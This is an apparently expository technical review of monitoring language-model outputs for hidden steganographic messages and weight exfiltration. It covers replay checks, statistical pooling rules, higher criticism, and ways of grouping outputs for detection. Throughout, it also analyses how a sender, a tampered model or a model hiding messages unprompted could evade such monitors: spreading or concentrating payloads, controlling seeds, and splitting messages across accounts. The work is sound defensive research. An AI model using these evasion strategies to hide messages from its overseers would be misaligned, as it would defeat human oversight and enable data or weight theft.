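The gap is 0 for "fast", 0.2 for "quick" and 1.6 for "prompt". Rounding can explain a tiny gap but is unlikely to explain one of 1.6. Rinberg and colleagues also estimate the probability that rounding errors of a given typical size would have caused the sent token to be selected.

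Replay can catch hidden messages that no test of the text alone can. Yan and colleagues list four hiding methods that leave the model's probabilities unchanged at every step. These methods essentially replace the random numbers with the encrypted message. The output is an ordinary sample from the model, so neither its perplexity nor any other property of the text reveals the message, but it does not match what the seed would produce.

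Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a customer could tell that a provider was running a model incorrectly. They introduced deliberate faults on three models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. They did not test hidden messages, but one of the faults is a useful stand-in. A server that uses the wrong seed also produces ordinary text that fails to match, and they could detect it reliably after 100 to 500 tokens. A sender who used every token for the message should be about as easy to detect. One who used one token in a hundred would be much harder to detect, because the other 99 would match. Without the seed, the monitor could fall back on average surprise, but this needed five to ten times as much text for some faults and can't detect a wrong seed at all.

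Replay tests whether the server followed the prescribed computation. If a user tells the model to hide a phrase, or the model does so unprompted, the server still follows that computation, so the replay reproduces the hidden message token for token and the output passes. The output of a model that an attacker has fine-tuned to leak secrets also passes if the verifier uses the same tampered weights. In these cases, the monitor has to judge the text itself.

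### What a thief could still send

Rinberg and colleagues designed their check to catch a compromised server stealing the model's weights. A separate system records every prompt, response and seed. A second server, which the thief must not control, replays a random selection, and a security team investigates serious discrepancies. If 1 per cent of responses carry hidden data, about 460 random checks give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. In the invented service, where messages are much rarer, the monitor would have to replay around 450,000 of the day's ten million outputs for the same chance, and would still have to recognise the message.

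The thief must also have no influence over the seed. Otherwise the server could try different seeds until an honest response happened to contain the right bits, and every token would match.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most that any thief could send without failing the check, rather than simulating a theft. A position can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits if the monitor would accept any of four tokens there, and none if it would accept only one. The sum over all positions is an upper limit for every hiding method, including those not yet invented.

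They used the replay score to sort tokens into three classes. A token that passes the threshold is "safe". One that fails is "suspicious" if it is among the model's eight most likely tokens at that point, and "dangerous" otherwise. The ceiling allows 3 bits for a suspicious token and about 16 for a dangerous one, which could be any token in the vocabulary. They needed the top-eight check because the score alone had assigned the highest level of suspicion to about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens.

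The measurements used honest responses of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts, with four open models. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, the ceiling was below 0.5 per cent of what an unchecked thief could send, hence the claim that the theft would take more than 200 times as long. An unchecked thief could send 16 bits per token, so 0.5 per cent is 0.08 bits per token, or about one bit every twelve tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates the monitor's benefit, because a thief who used all 16 bits would be sending gibberish. A thief who already had to write readable text would start from a lower rate, so the monitor would slow the theft less.

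The false-positive rate, which differs between the abstract and the introduction, is the share of honest tokens that the check marks as dangerous. The charts show it in per cent, which suggests that the introduction's 0.01 per cent is correct and the abstract left out the per cent sign. Even at the lower rate, if errors are independent, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token responses would contain at least one token marked dangerous. At the abstract's rate, nearly all of them would. In the invented service, 5 per cent is half a million outputs a day. The false-positive rate also excludes tokens marked suspicious, which could make up as much as another 0.5 per cent.

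So a single bad token can't serve as an alarm, and the monitor has to combine the scores of many. A thief who stays under the ceiling must keep choosing between nearly tied tokens, and will therefore pick the less expected one more often than rounding alone would cause. This excess accumulates over many tokens, even though no single choice is suspicious. The running test in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* also builds on replay.

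### What a pooled test needs from a score

A score that works well for judging single outputs may not work well when added up over many. Pooling works best with a continuous score, so that a slightly odd output adds a little to the total. In the invented service, with its strict threshold of 4.26, a monitor that stored only alarms would have no data from the guilty account to pool on about 94% of days.

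Extreme scores must also be rare on clean text. Suppose a harmless quirk gave one clean output in 1,000 a score of 50, while all the others followed the standard normal curve. The standard deviation of the scores would rise from 1 to about 1.9. A single such output would add 50 to an account's total, half as much as the 100 hidden messages. The usual remedy is to clip the scores, replacing every value above some maximum with the maximum. Karvonen and colleagues found that a well-chosen maximum could reduce the number of tokens they needed by a factor of more than five, and that the best choice depended on the fault. A low maximum suits a fault that changes many tokens a little, but it can hide one that changes a few tokens drastically.

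Finally, the average score on clean text has to stay the same across accounts, subjects and machines. If one innocent user's outputs score 0.1 higher than average, perhaps because they are all about organic chemistry, 1,000 of them add 100 to the total, exactly as much as the hidden messages add in the guilty account. Collecting more outputs from this user makes the false evidence stronger.

Replay reduces the influence of the subject on the score, but the score still varies with the equipment. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted several types of processor as honest, the harmless mismatches of Qwen3-30B varied so much that the average score could no longer distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. With identical equipment on both sides, a few thousand tokens were enough to tell them apart. One standard program for running the model differed from vLLM about as much as one of their deliberate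 faults did, and they left it out of the main comparison. The monitor has to decide whether such a difference is harmless, and that decision changes what counts as a clean score.

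## Combining the scores of many outputs

To combine the scores, the monitor needs a pooling rule, which turns the scores of a group of outputs into one number. The simplest rule is to add them up. In the invented service, the 1,000 scores of a clean account add up to about 0, with a standard deviation of √1,000, or 31.6. The hidden messages add 100 to the guilty account's total, which puts it about 3.2 standard deviations above the clean average. If the alarm threshold is set at that total, the monitor catches the guilty account on half of all days and wrongly flags about 8 clean accounts a day. About one alarm in 17 is then true, compared with one in 11,000 for single outputs.

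Pooling helps because the signal grows faster than the noise. With N outputs, the total shift grows in proportion to N, but the random errors partly cancel and grow only in proportion to √N. The evidence, measured in standard deviations, therefore grows with √N. After two days of outputs, the guilty account's total is 4.5 standard deviations above the clean average. A threshold at that height would flag a clean account in only about one two-day test in 26. If thinner messages shift the total half as much, the monitor needs four times as many outputs for the same evidence.

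The best rule for combining the scores depends on how the sender has spread the messages over the outputs, so adding up the scores isn't always best. The monitor usually doesn't know how the messages were spread.

### Ker's model

In Ker's model, the sender has N pictures and hides data in a fraction r of them, filling each of those to a proportion p of its capacity. The total payload is fixed, so the sender can trade r against p but can't change their product, which Ker writes as B. With 1,000 pictures and B = 0.01, the sender could fill ten pictures completely, half-fill twenty, or use 1 per cent of the capacity of every picture. The monitor sees all N pictures but doesn't know r or p. It has to decide whether r is zero, but doesn't have to identify which pictures hold the data.

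The monitor's detector estimates p for each picture, with some error. Ker assumes that hidden data moves the estimate up by p on average and leaves the pattern of errors unchanged. He calls this the shift hypothesis. If ψ(x) is the probability density of scores for clean pictures, the density for a picture with payload p is ψ(x − p), and the density for a picture drawn at random from the batch is

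f(x) = (1 − r)ψ(x) + rψ(x − p).

The invented service makes the same assumption, with r = 0.1 and a shift of 1, so B is 0.1.

Ker adopted the hypothesis mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. In his test on 3,000 pictures, it held approximately for one detector when the pictures were less than 80 per cent full, but less well for another. It fails for newer detectors. In *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2021), Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich found that larger payloads stretched the upper tail of the scores but hardly moved the peak. Some pictures' scores barely changed however much data they held, while others changed with only a little. Model responses probably vary in the same way. Ker's formulas are useful for comparing rules, but the exact error rates they give depend on an assumption that real scores may not meet.

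Ker compares rules by setting each rule's threshold so that the monitor catches half of the guilty batches, then calculating the false-positive rate. He chose this measure because the detection rate usually jumps from almost zero to well over half within a narrow range of false-positive rates, and it shows where that jump occurs.

### Counting, averaging and likelihood ratios

The crudest of Ker's three rules counts the scores above 0. About half the scores in a clean batch are positive, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as it is symmetric about 0. With hidden data in some pictures, the count rises. The false-positive rate at 50 per cent misses is

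1 − Φ(2√N · r · (Ψ(p) − ½)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Ψ(p) is the probability that a picture with payload p scores above 0. This rule is easy to defeat. A completely full picture adds one to the count at most, just like a picture with a modest payload, so the sender should fill as few pictures as possible.

Averaging uses the size of each score as well as its sign. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate is

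1 − Φ(√N · B/σ).

Only B appears in the formula, so the sender gains nothing by concentrating the payload or spreading it out.

The third rule is the generalised likelihood ratio test. For each score, it compares how probable that score is in a guilty batch with how probable it is in a clean one, and adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

ℓ = Σ ln[(1 − r) + r · ψ(xᵢ − p)/ψ(xᵢ)].

Since the monitor doesn't know r and p, a computer searches for the values that make ℓ largest. With the invented service's values, a score of 0 contributes −0.04 to the sum, a score of 1 contributes 0.06 and a score of 3 contributes 0.75. High scores therefore count for much more than in an average, and low scores can't cancel them as easily.

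The sender's best strategy against this rule depends on the size of the payload. If the sender spreads the payload over every picture, ℓ grows with the square of B, and for normally distributed scores it averages NB²/(2σ²). If the sender fills a few pictures completely, ℓ grows roughly in proportion to the number of full pictures, and so to B. The square is smaller when B is small, so a small payload is safest spread over every picture, and a large one is safest in a few full pictures. In Ker's calculations, a compromise between the two was never best.

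For all three rules, the false-positive rate falls roughly exponentially as N grows, provided the scores have a finite variance. In the invented service, the rate for averaging is about 1 in 1,300 after one day of outputs, 1 in 260,000 after two and 1 in 46 million after three, falling by a factor of about 200 with each extra day. To keep the risk constant, a sender can therefore increase the total payload only in proportion to √N.

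The rules differ a good deal in accuracy when applied to the same scores. To catch the guilty account on half of all days, a monitor that counts positive scores would wrongly flag about 154 clean accounts a day, compared with 8 for one that averages the scores. A likelihood ratio test would wrongly flag fewer than one a day if the monitor could set r and the shift to their true values in advance. Estimating them from the scores would reduce that advantage.

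The likelihood ratio test also has practical difficulties. The search for r and p can settle on the wrong values, so Ker tried a coarse grid of starting points to make this unlikely. The threshold is also hard to set, because the standard theory for such tests doesn't apply when "no hidden data" lies at the edge of the range of possible values. Ker instead fitted a curve to the results of 2,500 simulated clean batches. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) cites proofs that in a similar problem the maximised ratio grows without limit on clean data as N increases. A threshold that suits one batch size may therefore be too low for a much larger one.

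### Ker's experiment

Ker used his 14,000 photographs to test these rules and a refinement of the first that ranks the scores by size. He hid data by overwriting the last binary digit of pixel values, a weak method that existing detectors could measure fairly well. For each batch size, from 10 to 4,000 pictures, he drew 10,000 clean batches to learn how the pooled statistic behaves without hidden data. He then drew 1,000 batches with hidden data for each way of spreading the payload.

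| Average payload (share of capacity) | No detection | Poor detection | Much better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | – | 10 pictures | 100 pictures |
| 0.3 per cent | 10 pictures | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 4,000 pictures |

Reducing the payload tenfold, from 1 to 0.1 per cent, raised the number of pictures at which detection was poor from 10 to 1,000. This hundredfold increase is what would be expected from growth with √N, although Ker tested too few batch sizes to measure it precisely. With more pictures, the false-positive rate fell quickly, in some cases to below 1 in a million. Ker estimated these very low rates from curves fitted to the clean batches, so they are reliable only if the curves still fit far out in the tails.

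Averaging was generally the best rule for the payloads and batch sizes that Ker tested, though the likelihood ratio test seemed likely to do better in larger batches. Counting positive scores worked very well against a sender who hid data in most of the pictures, but poorly otherwise. Ker also ran the detector once on a single montage of all the pictures, which did slightly worse than averaging.

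The photographs suited the theory unusually well because the detector's average error on them was close to zero. The average error was further from zero on other kinds of picture, and even a tiny constant error ruins a pooled test. The results support Ker's account of how evidence builds up, but the batch sizes apply only to one detector and one way of hiding data.

### Why extreme scores spoil an average

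The good results for averaging are surprising, because the detector's errors had very heavy tails. The errors fitted a bell-shaped curve on which the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.61, so doubling x makes such an error only three times rarer, however large x is. On a normal curve, doubling x from 4 to 8 standard deviations makes such an error about 50 billion times rarer.

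When the exponent is below 2, the variance is infinite and the total error no longer grows in proportion to √N. The largest error in a batch grows roughly in proportion to N^0.62, which is faster than √N, so a single odd picture can outweigh all the others combined. The error of the average still shrinks, but in proportion to N^−0.38 instead of N^−0.5. Halving it takes about six times as many pictures instead of four times as many, and cutting it to a tenth takes more than 400 times as many instead of 100.

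The effect on false alarms is worse. If the variance is finite, the false-positive rate falls exponentially as the batch grows, but with Ker's exponent, theory predicts that a batch ten times as large cuts the rate only to about a quarter. The change around an exponent of 2 is gradual, since just above 2, √N growth appears only in enormous batches.

The likelihood ratio test largely avoids the problem. If clean pictures sometimes produce extreme scores, an extreme score is almost as likely to come from a clean picture as from one with hidden data, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the logarithm of that ratio adds little to the sum. A simpler remedy is to clip the scores to a fixed minimum and maximum. Clipped scores always have a finite variance, so the error in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

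### Thin and concentrated messages

Even when the scores are well behaved, an average can't distinguish a faint signal in every output from a strong one in a few. Suppose the sender in the invented service can divide the total shift of 100 among the account's 1,000 outputs in any way. The table compares three ways to divide it, with the second and third columns giving the excess over a clean account in standard deviations.

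| How the sender spreads the shift | Excess of positive scores | Excess of the total | Expected number of scores above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in all 1,000 outputs | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100 outputs | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 4 in 25 outputs | 0.8 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| Clean account | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

A monitor that adds up the scores cannot tell the three apart. If it instead counts scores above 4, it will almost certainly detect the concentrated messages. A clean account has three or more such scores on only about one day in 190,000, while the account with 25 strong signals has about a dozen every day. But this count is useless against the thin spread, because adding 0.1 to every score hardly changes how many exceed 4.

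The sender's best choice therefore depends on the monitor's rule. Ker found it counterintuitive that concentrating the payload is often safest, and pointed out that it can't be safest against every rule. A monitor that counted scores above 1 would soon detect completely full pictures, although it would miss nearly everything else. He left such thresholds out of his study because the monitor and the sender would each have to guess the other's choice, and the resulting game can be intractable.

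### Higher criticism

A monitor that counts the outputs scoring above a threshold can try many thresholds if it doesn't know which to use. In 1976 the statistician John Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is higher than chance would produce. He called this higher criticism, a term from biblical scholarship. In his example, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, and a senior colleague replies that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Donoho and Jin extended Tukey's single 5 per cent level to a range of levels.

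The monitor first converts each score into a p-value, the probability that a clean output would score at least as high. For clean outputs, about 1 per cent of p-values fall below 0.01, about 5 per cent below 0.05, and so on. The monitor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates, for the i-th smallest,

√N · (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

The higher criticism statistic is the largest number of standard deviations by which the count of p-values up to any point exceeds the count expected by chance. The search for this maximum usually covers only the smaller half of the p-values. In the invented service, for example, a clean account has about 23 scores above 2, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The guilty account has about 36, an excess of 2.9 standard deviations.

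The largest of several values is more likely to be high by chance than a single count, so it needs a higher threshold. Most of these chance highs come from the very smallest p-value. One in every thousand clean batches of 1,000 scores contains a p-value below one in a million, and that score alone gives a statistic of about 32. The usual solution is to skip p-values below 1/N. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated both versions for batches of 1,000. For a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the threshold was 30.3 for the original statistic and 5.0 for the modified one.

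With the modified statistic, the 25 strong signals produce an expected excess of about 20, far above the threshold. For 100 outputs with a shift of 1, the largest expected excess is only about 3.1, so this test would usually miss the guilty account. A monitor that adds up the scores would catch it on 53 per cent of days at the same false-positive rate. Higher criticism is useful for finding rare signals, but it loses some power when signals are common and faint.

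The theory of higher criticism also describes the limits of any pooled test. Write the fraction of outputs with a hidden message as N^−β and the shift as √(2a ln N). The largest of N clean scores is about √(2 ln N), so a measures how the shift compares with the luckiest clean output. If β is below ½, more than √N outputs have messages and their sum can reveal them. For rarer messages, a has to exceed a detection boundary:

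- β − ½, if β is between ½ and ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between ¾ and 1.

Below the boundary, no test can reliably tell guilty batches from clean ones, even if the monitor knows the fraction and the shift. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds above the boundary without using either value. A test that uses only the highest score has the same boundary when β is at least ¾, but when messages are more common, it fails in some cases where higher criticism succeeds.

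The guilty account has messages in 100 of 1,000 outputs, so β is ⅓ and adding up the scores is reasonable. If the monitor put all ten million of the day's outputs into a single batch, the same 100 messages would give a β of about 0.71, and the boundary would be a shift of 2.6. The actual shift is 1, so no pooling rule could find them. The boundary is exact only as N approaches infinity, so 2.6 is approximate, but a shift of 1 is far below it.

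The most informative threshold can be well above the size of the shift. Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, 1,000 of which were shifted by 2.04. The sum of such scores would be expected to be about 2 standard deviations above its clean average. The expected excess is 3.4 standard deviations for a count of scores above 2.04, and 4.7 for a count above 3.5. The higher threshold excludes more of the shifted scores, but it excludes an even larger share of the clean ones. For weak signals in very large batches, the best threshold approaches twice the shift. In 100 repetitions of the simulation, the higher criticism values for guilty and clean batches were well separated.

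Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, proved that higher criticism remains optimal for a wide range of distributions, not just the normal, under mild conditions. But the monitor must be able to calculate accurate p-values, and the basic version assumes that the scores are independent. An example in Donoho and Jin's review suggests how much independence matters. For measurements of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients, the statistic was 6.1. Simulations with independent normal scores put the probability of such a high value at about 1 in 20,000, while repeated shuffling of the actual data put it at about 1 in 100. If a monitor tested 10,000 accounts once a day, the first probability would mean about one false alarm every two days, and the second about 100 a day. Responses from one conversation share a subject and a style, so their scores are also unlikely to be independent.

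Higher criticism also doesn't identify which outputs contain messages. It can show that a batch has too many high scores even when most of those scores come from clean outputs. A reviewer would then know that the account is suspicious but not which outputs to read.

### Weighting the scores

A monitor that knows where hidden data would have the greatest effect can do better than treat every score alike. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, let each picture have its own shift sᵢ. They assume that the errors are independent and normal, with the same standard deviation σ. If the monitor knows all the shifts, the most powerful rule is the weighted sum

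Σ sᵢxᵢ,

in which each score xᵢ counts in proportion to the shift that hidden data would cause. The distance between guilty and clean batches is then √(Σ sᵢ²)/σ standard deviations. For a plain average it is Σ sᵢ/(σ√N), which is smaller unless all the shifts are equal.

Suppose an account receives 500 long responses, in which hidden messages raise the score by 0.19, and 500 short ones, in which they raise it by only 0.01. The total shift is again 100, and averaging puts the account 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for clean accounts. The weighted sum puts it 4.3 above, because it gives very little weight to the short responses, which add noise and almost no signal. If the threshold is set to catch half of such accounts, a monitor watching 10,000 clean accounts would raise about 8 false alarms a day with averaging and one every nine or ten days with the weighted sum.

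The weights are hard to find. To calculate a picture's exact shift, the monitor would need the clean original and the size of the payload. Dworetzky and Fridrich therefore used a curve that predicts the average shift from the payload. They still gave the monitor the true payloads, and acknowledge that this makes it unrealistically well informed. Yousfi and colleagues tested a monitor that had to estimate the payloads from the suspect pictures. In eight comparisons, a weighted version of the AUROC changed by at most 0.014. This is encouraging, but the monitor still knew the sender's method of spreading, the average payload and the type of detector that the sender had consulted.

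Their experiments also confirmed that averaging loses most when the sender spreads the payload very unevenly. Using only the highest score worked so badly that they left out the results. But against a sender who tries to cause the same shift in every picture, Dworetzky and Fridrich considered averaging close to optimal, as the formula suggests.

A larger batch can help the sender. When Yousfi and colleagues increased the batch size while keeping the average payload constant, detection at first became harder. With more pictures to choose from, the sender was more likely to have some whose detector scores barely changed when data was hidden in them, and could put most of the data there. In still larger batches, the accumulating evidence outweighed this advantage. Someone hiding messages in model responses could use the same tactic if they had a detector similar to the monitor's.

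### Learning a rule from examples

A monitor can learn a rule for combining scores from examples instead of deriving one from assumptions about the sender. In *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019) turned the scores of each batch into a smoothed histogram with 100 points. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then learned a weight for each point from batches with and without hidden messages.

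A weighted histogram can approximate several of the simpler rules. If the weights rise steadily with the score, the result is an average. If they are zero up to some score and equal above it, the result is a count of high scores. Weights that follow the logarithm of the likelihood ratio give the best test for a known r and p. The classifier can learn any of these weightings or one in between. The histogram has the same number of points regardless of how many pictures are in the batch.

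Zakaria and colleagues trained the rule on six ways of spreading a payload, including filling a few pictures, dividing the data evenly and adjusting it to the content of each picture. They used batches of 2 to 200 pictures and measured error as the average of the false-positive and miss rates. Over all six methods, the learned rule's error was about 2 percentage points lower than the error from averaging the scores or taking their maximum. It was only about 0.8 points higher than the error of a classifier trained specifically for the method the sender used.

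So a monitor may not need to know which of several familiar methods the sender has chosen. The comparison with the specialised classifiers is less certain, because the general rule did better than they did on two of the six methods. A classifier with more information shouldn't do worse, so the specialised ones could probably have been better.

The experiment was also easier than real monitoring. Zakaria and colleagues trained a separate rule for each batch size, kept the average payload constant, hid data in half of the test batches and tested only methods that had appeared in training, though a careful sender would use an unfamiliar one. Filling a few pictures was the easiest method to detect, although it was the sender's best choice against some of Ker's rules. This again suggests that a sender can't choose well without guessing how the monitor will pool scores.

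### Choosing a rule

A monitor that does not know how an account spreads its signal across outputs can combine two simple rules and divide the permitted false alarms between them. Suppose the invented service accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, or ten clean accounts a day. It could allot half of these to an alarm based on the total and half to an alarm for any account with at least two scores above 4. The daily chance of catching the guilty account from its total would fall from 53 to 45 per cent. But the monitor would almost certainly catch the account with 25 strong signals on the first day, whereas the total alone would give it only about an even chance of doing so.

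The table matches each rule to what the monitor knows.

| What the monitor knows about the spreading | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Average plus a count of very high scores | Slightly weaker than the better of the two alone |
| Many outputs have faint signals | Average, with extreme scores clipped | Wastes the evidence in a few strong signals |
| Many outputs have faint signals, but the size of the scores is unreliable | Count of scores above the clean median | A huge score counts no more than a slightly raised one |
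| A few outputs have strong signals | Count of scores above a high threshold | Misses thinly spread messages |
| Signals are rare, but their number and strength are unknown | Higher criticism | Needs accurate p-values; weaker than averaging for common, faint signals |
| A fraction of outputs share the same shift, but both numbers are unknown | Generalised likelihood ratio | Needs the exact distribution of clean scores; hard to set a threshold |
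| The expected shift in each output | Weighted sum | Wrong weights can discard the signal |
| A list of likely methods, with examples of each | Learned rule | Untested on unfamiliar methods |

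## Deciding which outputs to pool together

Ker took the group of outputs to pool as given, for example all the pictures on one suspect's hard disk. A service that answers thousands of people has to choose a group, such as everything it produced in a day, everything it sent to one account or everything in one conversation. The same hidden messages may be easy to detect in one of these groups and undetectable in another.

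Pooling helps only if the stego outputs are concentrated in the group. Suppose that a group contains N outputs, that k of them carry messages, and that each message raises the score by s standard deviations. The total rises by ks and its noise is √N, so the group lies

ks / √N

standard deviations above the clean average. An extra clean output increases N but not k, so it dilutes the evidence.

In the invented service, k is 100 and s is 1. If the monitor pools all ten million of the day's outputs, the total is only 0.03 standard deviations above the clean average, which is too little to detect. If it pools by account, the guilty account's total is 3.2 standard deviations above. With 10,000 accounts to test, a monitor that accepts an average of one false alarm per round of tests has a threshold of 3.72 standard deviations.

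| Outputs pooled | Guilty account's distance from the clean average | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.2 | 29% |
| 2 days | 4.5 | 77% |
| 3 days | 5.5 | 96% |
| 7 days | 8.4 | over 99.99% |

Each row assumes a single test at the end of the period, because checking the running total daily would create more chances for false alarms.

Now suppose that the same 100 messages are spread across 100 accounts, one each. Each guilty account then lies only 0.03 standard deviations above the average. The monitor would flag such an account on about 1.13 days in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a clean account. Even if each account received a message every day, it would need 10,000 days, or 27 years, to accumulate the evidence that the single guilty account provides in one day.

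The formula also shows how diluted a group can be before pooling stops helping. When k equals √N, the group's total lies s standard deviations above the average, the same distance as the score of a single stego output. An account with 1,000 outputs therefore needs more than about 32 stego outputs before its total is better evidence than the score of one of them.

### Pooling tweets by user

Wilson, Blunsom and Ker (2015) directly tested grouping text by user in *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter*. They tried to detect CoverTweet, a program that hides one, two or four bits in a tweet by paraphrasing it. They automatically produced a million stego tweets for 1,000 users. For a smaller set, a person chose the most fluent paraphrase that carried the right bits.

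With one bit hidden in each tweet, detection from single tweets was barely better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC was 0.55 for the automatic version and 0.51 for the version with a human operator. The researchers then described each batch of tweets from one user by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of every feature they had measured. For batches of 100 tweets from the automatic version, the AUROC rose to 0.96.

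This is somewhat better than adding up scores should achieve. If the scores were normal, an AUROC of 0.55 would correspond to a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations. Adding up a hundred such scores would put the total 1.8 standard deviations above the clean average, for an AUROC of about 0.90. The improvement beyond that may come from the batch statistics, since a variance or a maximum can reveal changes that hardly affect a mean.

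The guilty users in this experiment were unusually easy to detect, however, because every tweet in their batches carried payload. (About half of the one-bit tweets needed no change, because the original happened to carry the right bit.) If only ten tweets in a batch of 100 had carried a message, adding up the scores would have given an AUROC of 0.55, the same as for a single stego tweet. The human operator also made detection harder. Even with four bits per tweet and batches of 100, the error rate was 21 per cent, and this result comes from only ten users.

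### Which group gathers the messages

The best way to group outputs depends on what the guilty ones have in common, which depends on the sender. The table applies the formula to five patterns in the invented service.

| Group | Example of a pattern it suits | Distance in this group | Distance when pooled by account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | One account receives 100 messages | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Conversation | The 100 messages fill five of the account's conversations, with 20 outputs each | 4.5 in each | 3.2 |
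| Agent pair | The 100 messages are among 200 outputs that one agent sends to another | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Model version | One of ten versions hides a message in 1 per cent of its million outputs | 10 | 0.03 |
| Destination | 100 accounts each send one message to a website that receives 1,000 outputs | 3.2 | 0.03 |

Pooling by account is the obvious choice when a user has a model write messages to a friend, and the service can suspend an account in response to an alarm. But if the user spread 100 messages evenly over ten accounts, each account would lie only 0.32 standard deviations above the average. The monitor would first have to link the accounts, perhaps through payment details.

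Conversations are smaller groups than accounts, so there are more of them to test. If every conversation has 20 outputs, the service has 500,000 conversations a day, and the threshold for one expected false alarm a day rises from 3.72 to 4.61. Even with the higher threshold, the monitor would catch at least one of the five full conversations on 95 per cent of days, compared with 29 per cent for the account total. But if the sender puts two messages in each of the account's 50 conversations, the monitor would catch at least one conversation on only about one day in 1,300.

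Extra tests make detection only slightly harder. Suppose the 10,000 accounts belong to agents, programs in which a model acts on its own and may write to other agents. They could form about 50 million pairs, but testing them all would raise the threshold only to about 5.5. The monitor would then catch the pair in the table on 94 per cent of days. The greater danger of small groups is that they split up the messages.

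Grouping by model version works well for catching an attacker who has tampered with the model itself, as in *TrojanStego*, because the messages then reach every user and no single account looks odd. But the distance of 10 comes from an average score only 0.01 higher than normal, and a new version that writes in a slightly different style could easily produce the same difference.

Pooling outputs by destination is useful when many accounts feed one receiver, for instance when a company publishes summaries from a tampered model and the attacker reads them on its website. The monitor can do this only if it knows where the outputs go. A service knows the address when it sends an e-mail on a user's behalf, but it doesn't know where someone pastes an answer copied from a chat window. Dilution is a problem here too. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* assumes that only a few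 images in a channel carry data and the rest are decoys, and warns that pooling may fail in practice.

Pooling also requires choosing a time period. Doubling a group improves the evidence only if the new half contains at least 41 per cent as many messages as the old half (√2 − 1, from the formula). If a sender is active for one day and then stops, pooling over the week instead of that day reduces the distance from 3.2 to 1.2. A steady sender is easier to catch over a week, unless the longer period also gives them better places to hide messages. Dworetzky and Fridrich report in *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography* that this advantage to the sender from larger batches, already seen in experiments with images, occurs under a wide range of conditions.

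### Allowing for thousands of tests

A monitor that tests 10,000 clean accounts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent will flag about 100 of them each round. Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025), in *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis*, give the difficulty of finding a sender in a social network as one reason for controlling false alarms. The threshold of 3.72 sets the expected number of false alarms at one per round, which is convenient when the monitor knows how many its reviewers can handle. Two other corrections are also common.

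The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. To keep this chance to at most 10 per cent, the monitor divides 10 per cent by the number of tests, which allows each account a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and gives a threshold of 4.26. The correction is valid whether or not the accounts' totals are independent. However, it lowers the chance of catching the guilty account, to about 14 per cent after one day and 58 per cent after two.

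The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counting the share as zero when there are no alarms. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure for controlling it in 1995. Their procedure adjusts the threshold to the data. The monitor sorts the accounts' p-values from smallest to largest. For a limit of 10 per cent and 10,000 accounts, it finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i in 100,000, and flags the first i accounts. An account flagged alone needs a p-value of at most 1 in 100,000, which is the Bonferroni limit, but 50 accounts can be flagged together if each has a p-value of at most 50 in 100,000.

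The table compares the three corrections after one day, when one account or 100 accounts receive 100 messages each. It assumes independent totals.

| Correction | One guilty account: true and false alarms | 100 guilty accounts: true and false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One expected false alarm | 0.29 and 1 | 29 and 1 |
| Bonferroni at 10% | 0.14 and 0.1 | 14 and 0.1 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 0.14 and 0.14 | 45 and 5 |

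With 100 guilty accounts, controlling the false discovery rate finds more than three times as many as Bonferroni, and nine-tenths of its alarms are true. With one guilty account, it finds hardly any more than Bonferroni, and only half of its alarms are true. This doesn't break the 10 per cent guarantee, which is an average over all days, because most days have no alarms and count as zero. But a reviewer sees only the days with alarms. A limit on the false discovery rate therefore doesn't guarantee high alarm precision when guilty accounts are rare. If no accounts are guilty, every alarm is false, and the procedure still raises at least one on about one day in ten.

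A monitor can also split the permitted false alarms between several kinds of group, as it can between two pooling rules. If it allows half a false alarm a day for accounts and half for conversations, its chance of catching evenly spread messages from the account's total falls from 29 to 23 per cent. Its chance of catching at least one of the five full conversations from that conversation's total falls from 95 to 91 per cent.

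### Ranking accounts by how unusual they are

All these thresholds require the monitor to know how clean scores behave. Ker and Pevný developed a way to look for a guilty user without a clean sample by comparing users with one another, and tested it on images.

*Universal Batch Steganalysis* (Pevný, 2014) describes a method that first reduces each picture to 274 numbers, called features, which are more sensitive to small changes in the file than to what the picture shows. It then represents each user, called an "actor", as a cloud of points, one for each of the user's pictures.

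The next step measures the distance between every two clouds by maximum mean discrepancy. For one actor's pictures x₁, x₂ and so on and another's y₁, y₂ and so on, this is the average, over all pairs i < j, of

κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + κ(yᵢ, yⱼ) − κ(xᵢ, yⱼ) − κ(xⱼ, yᵢ).

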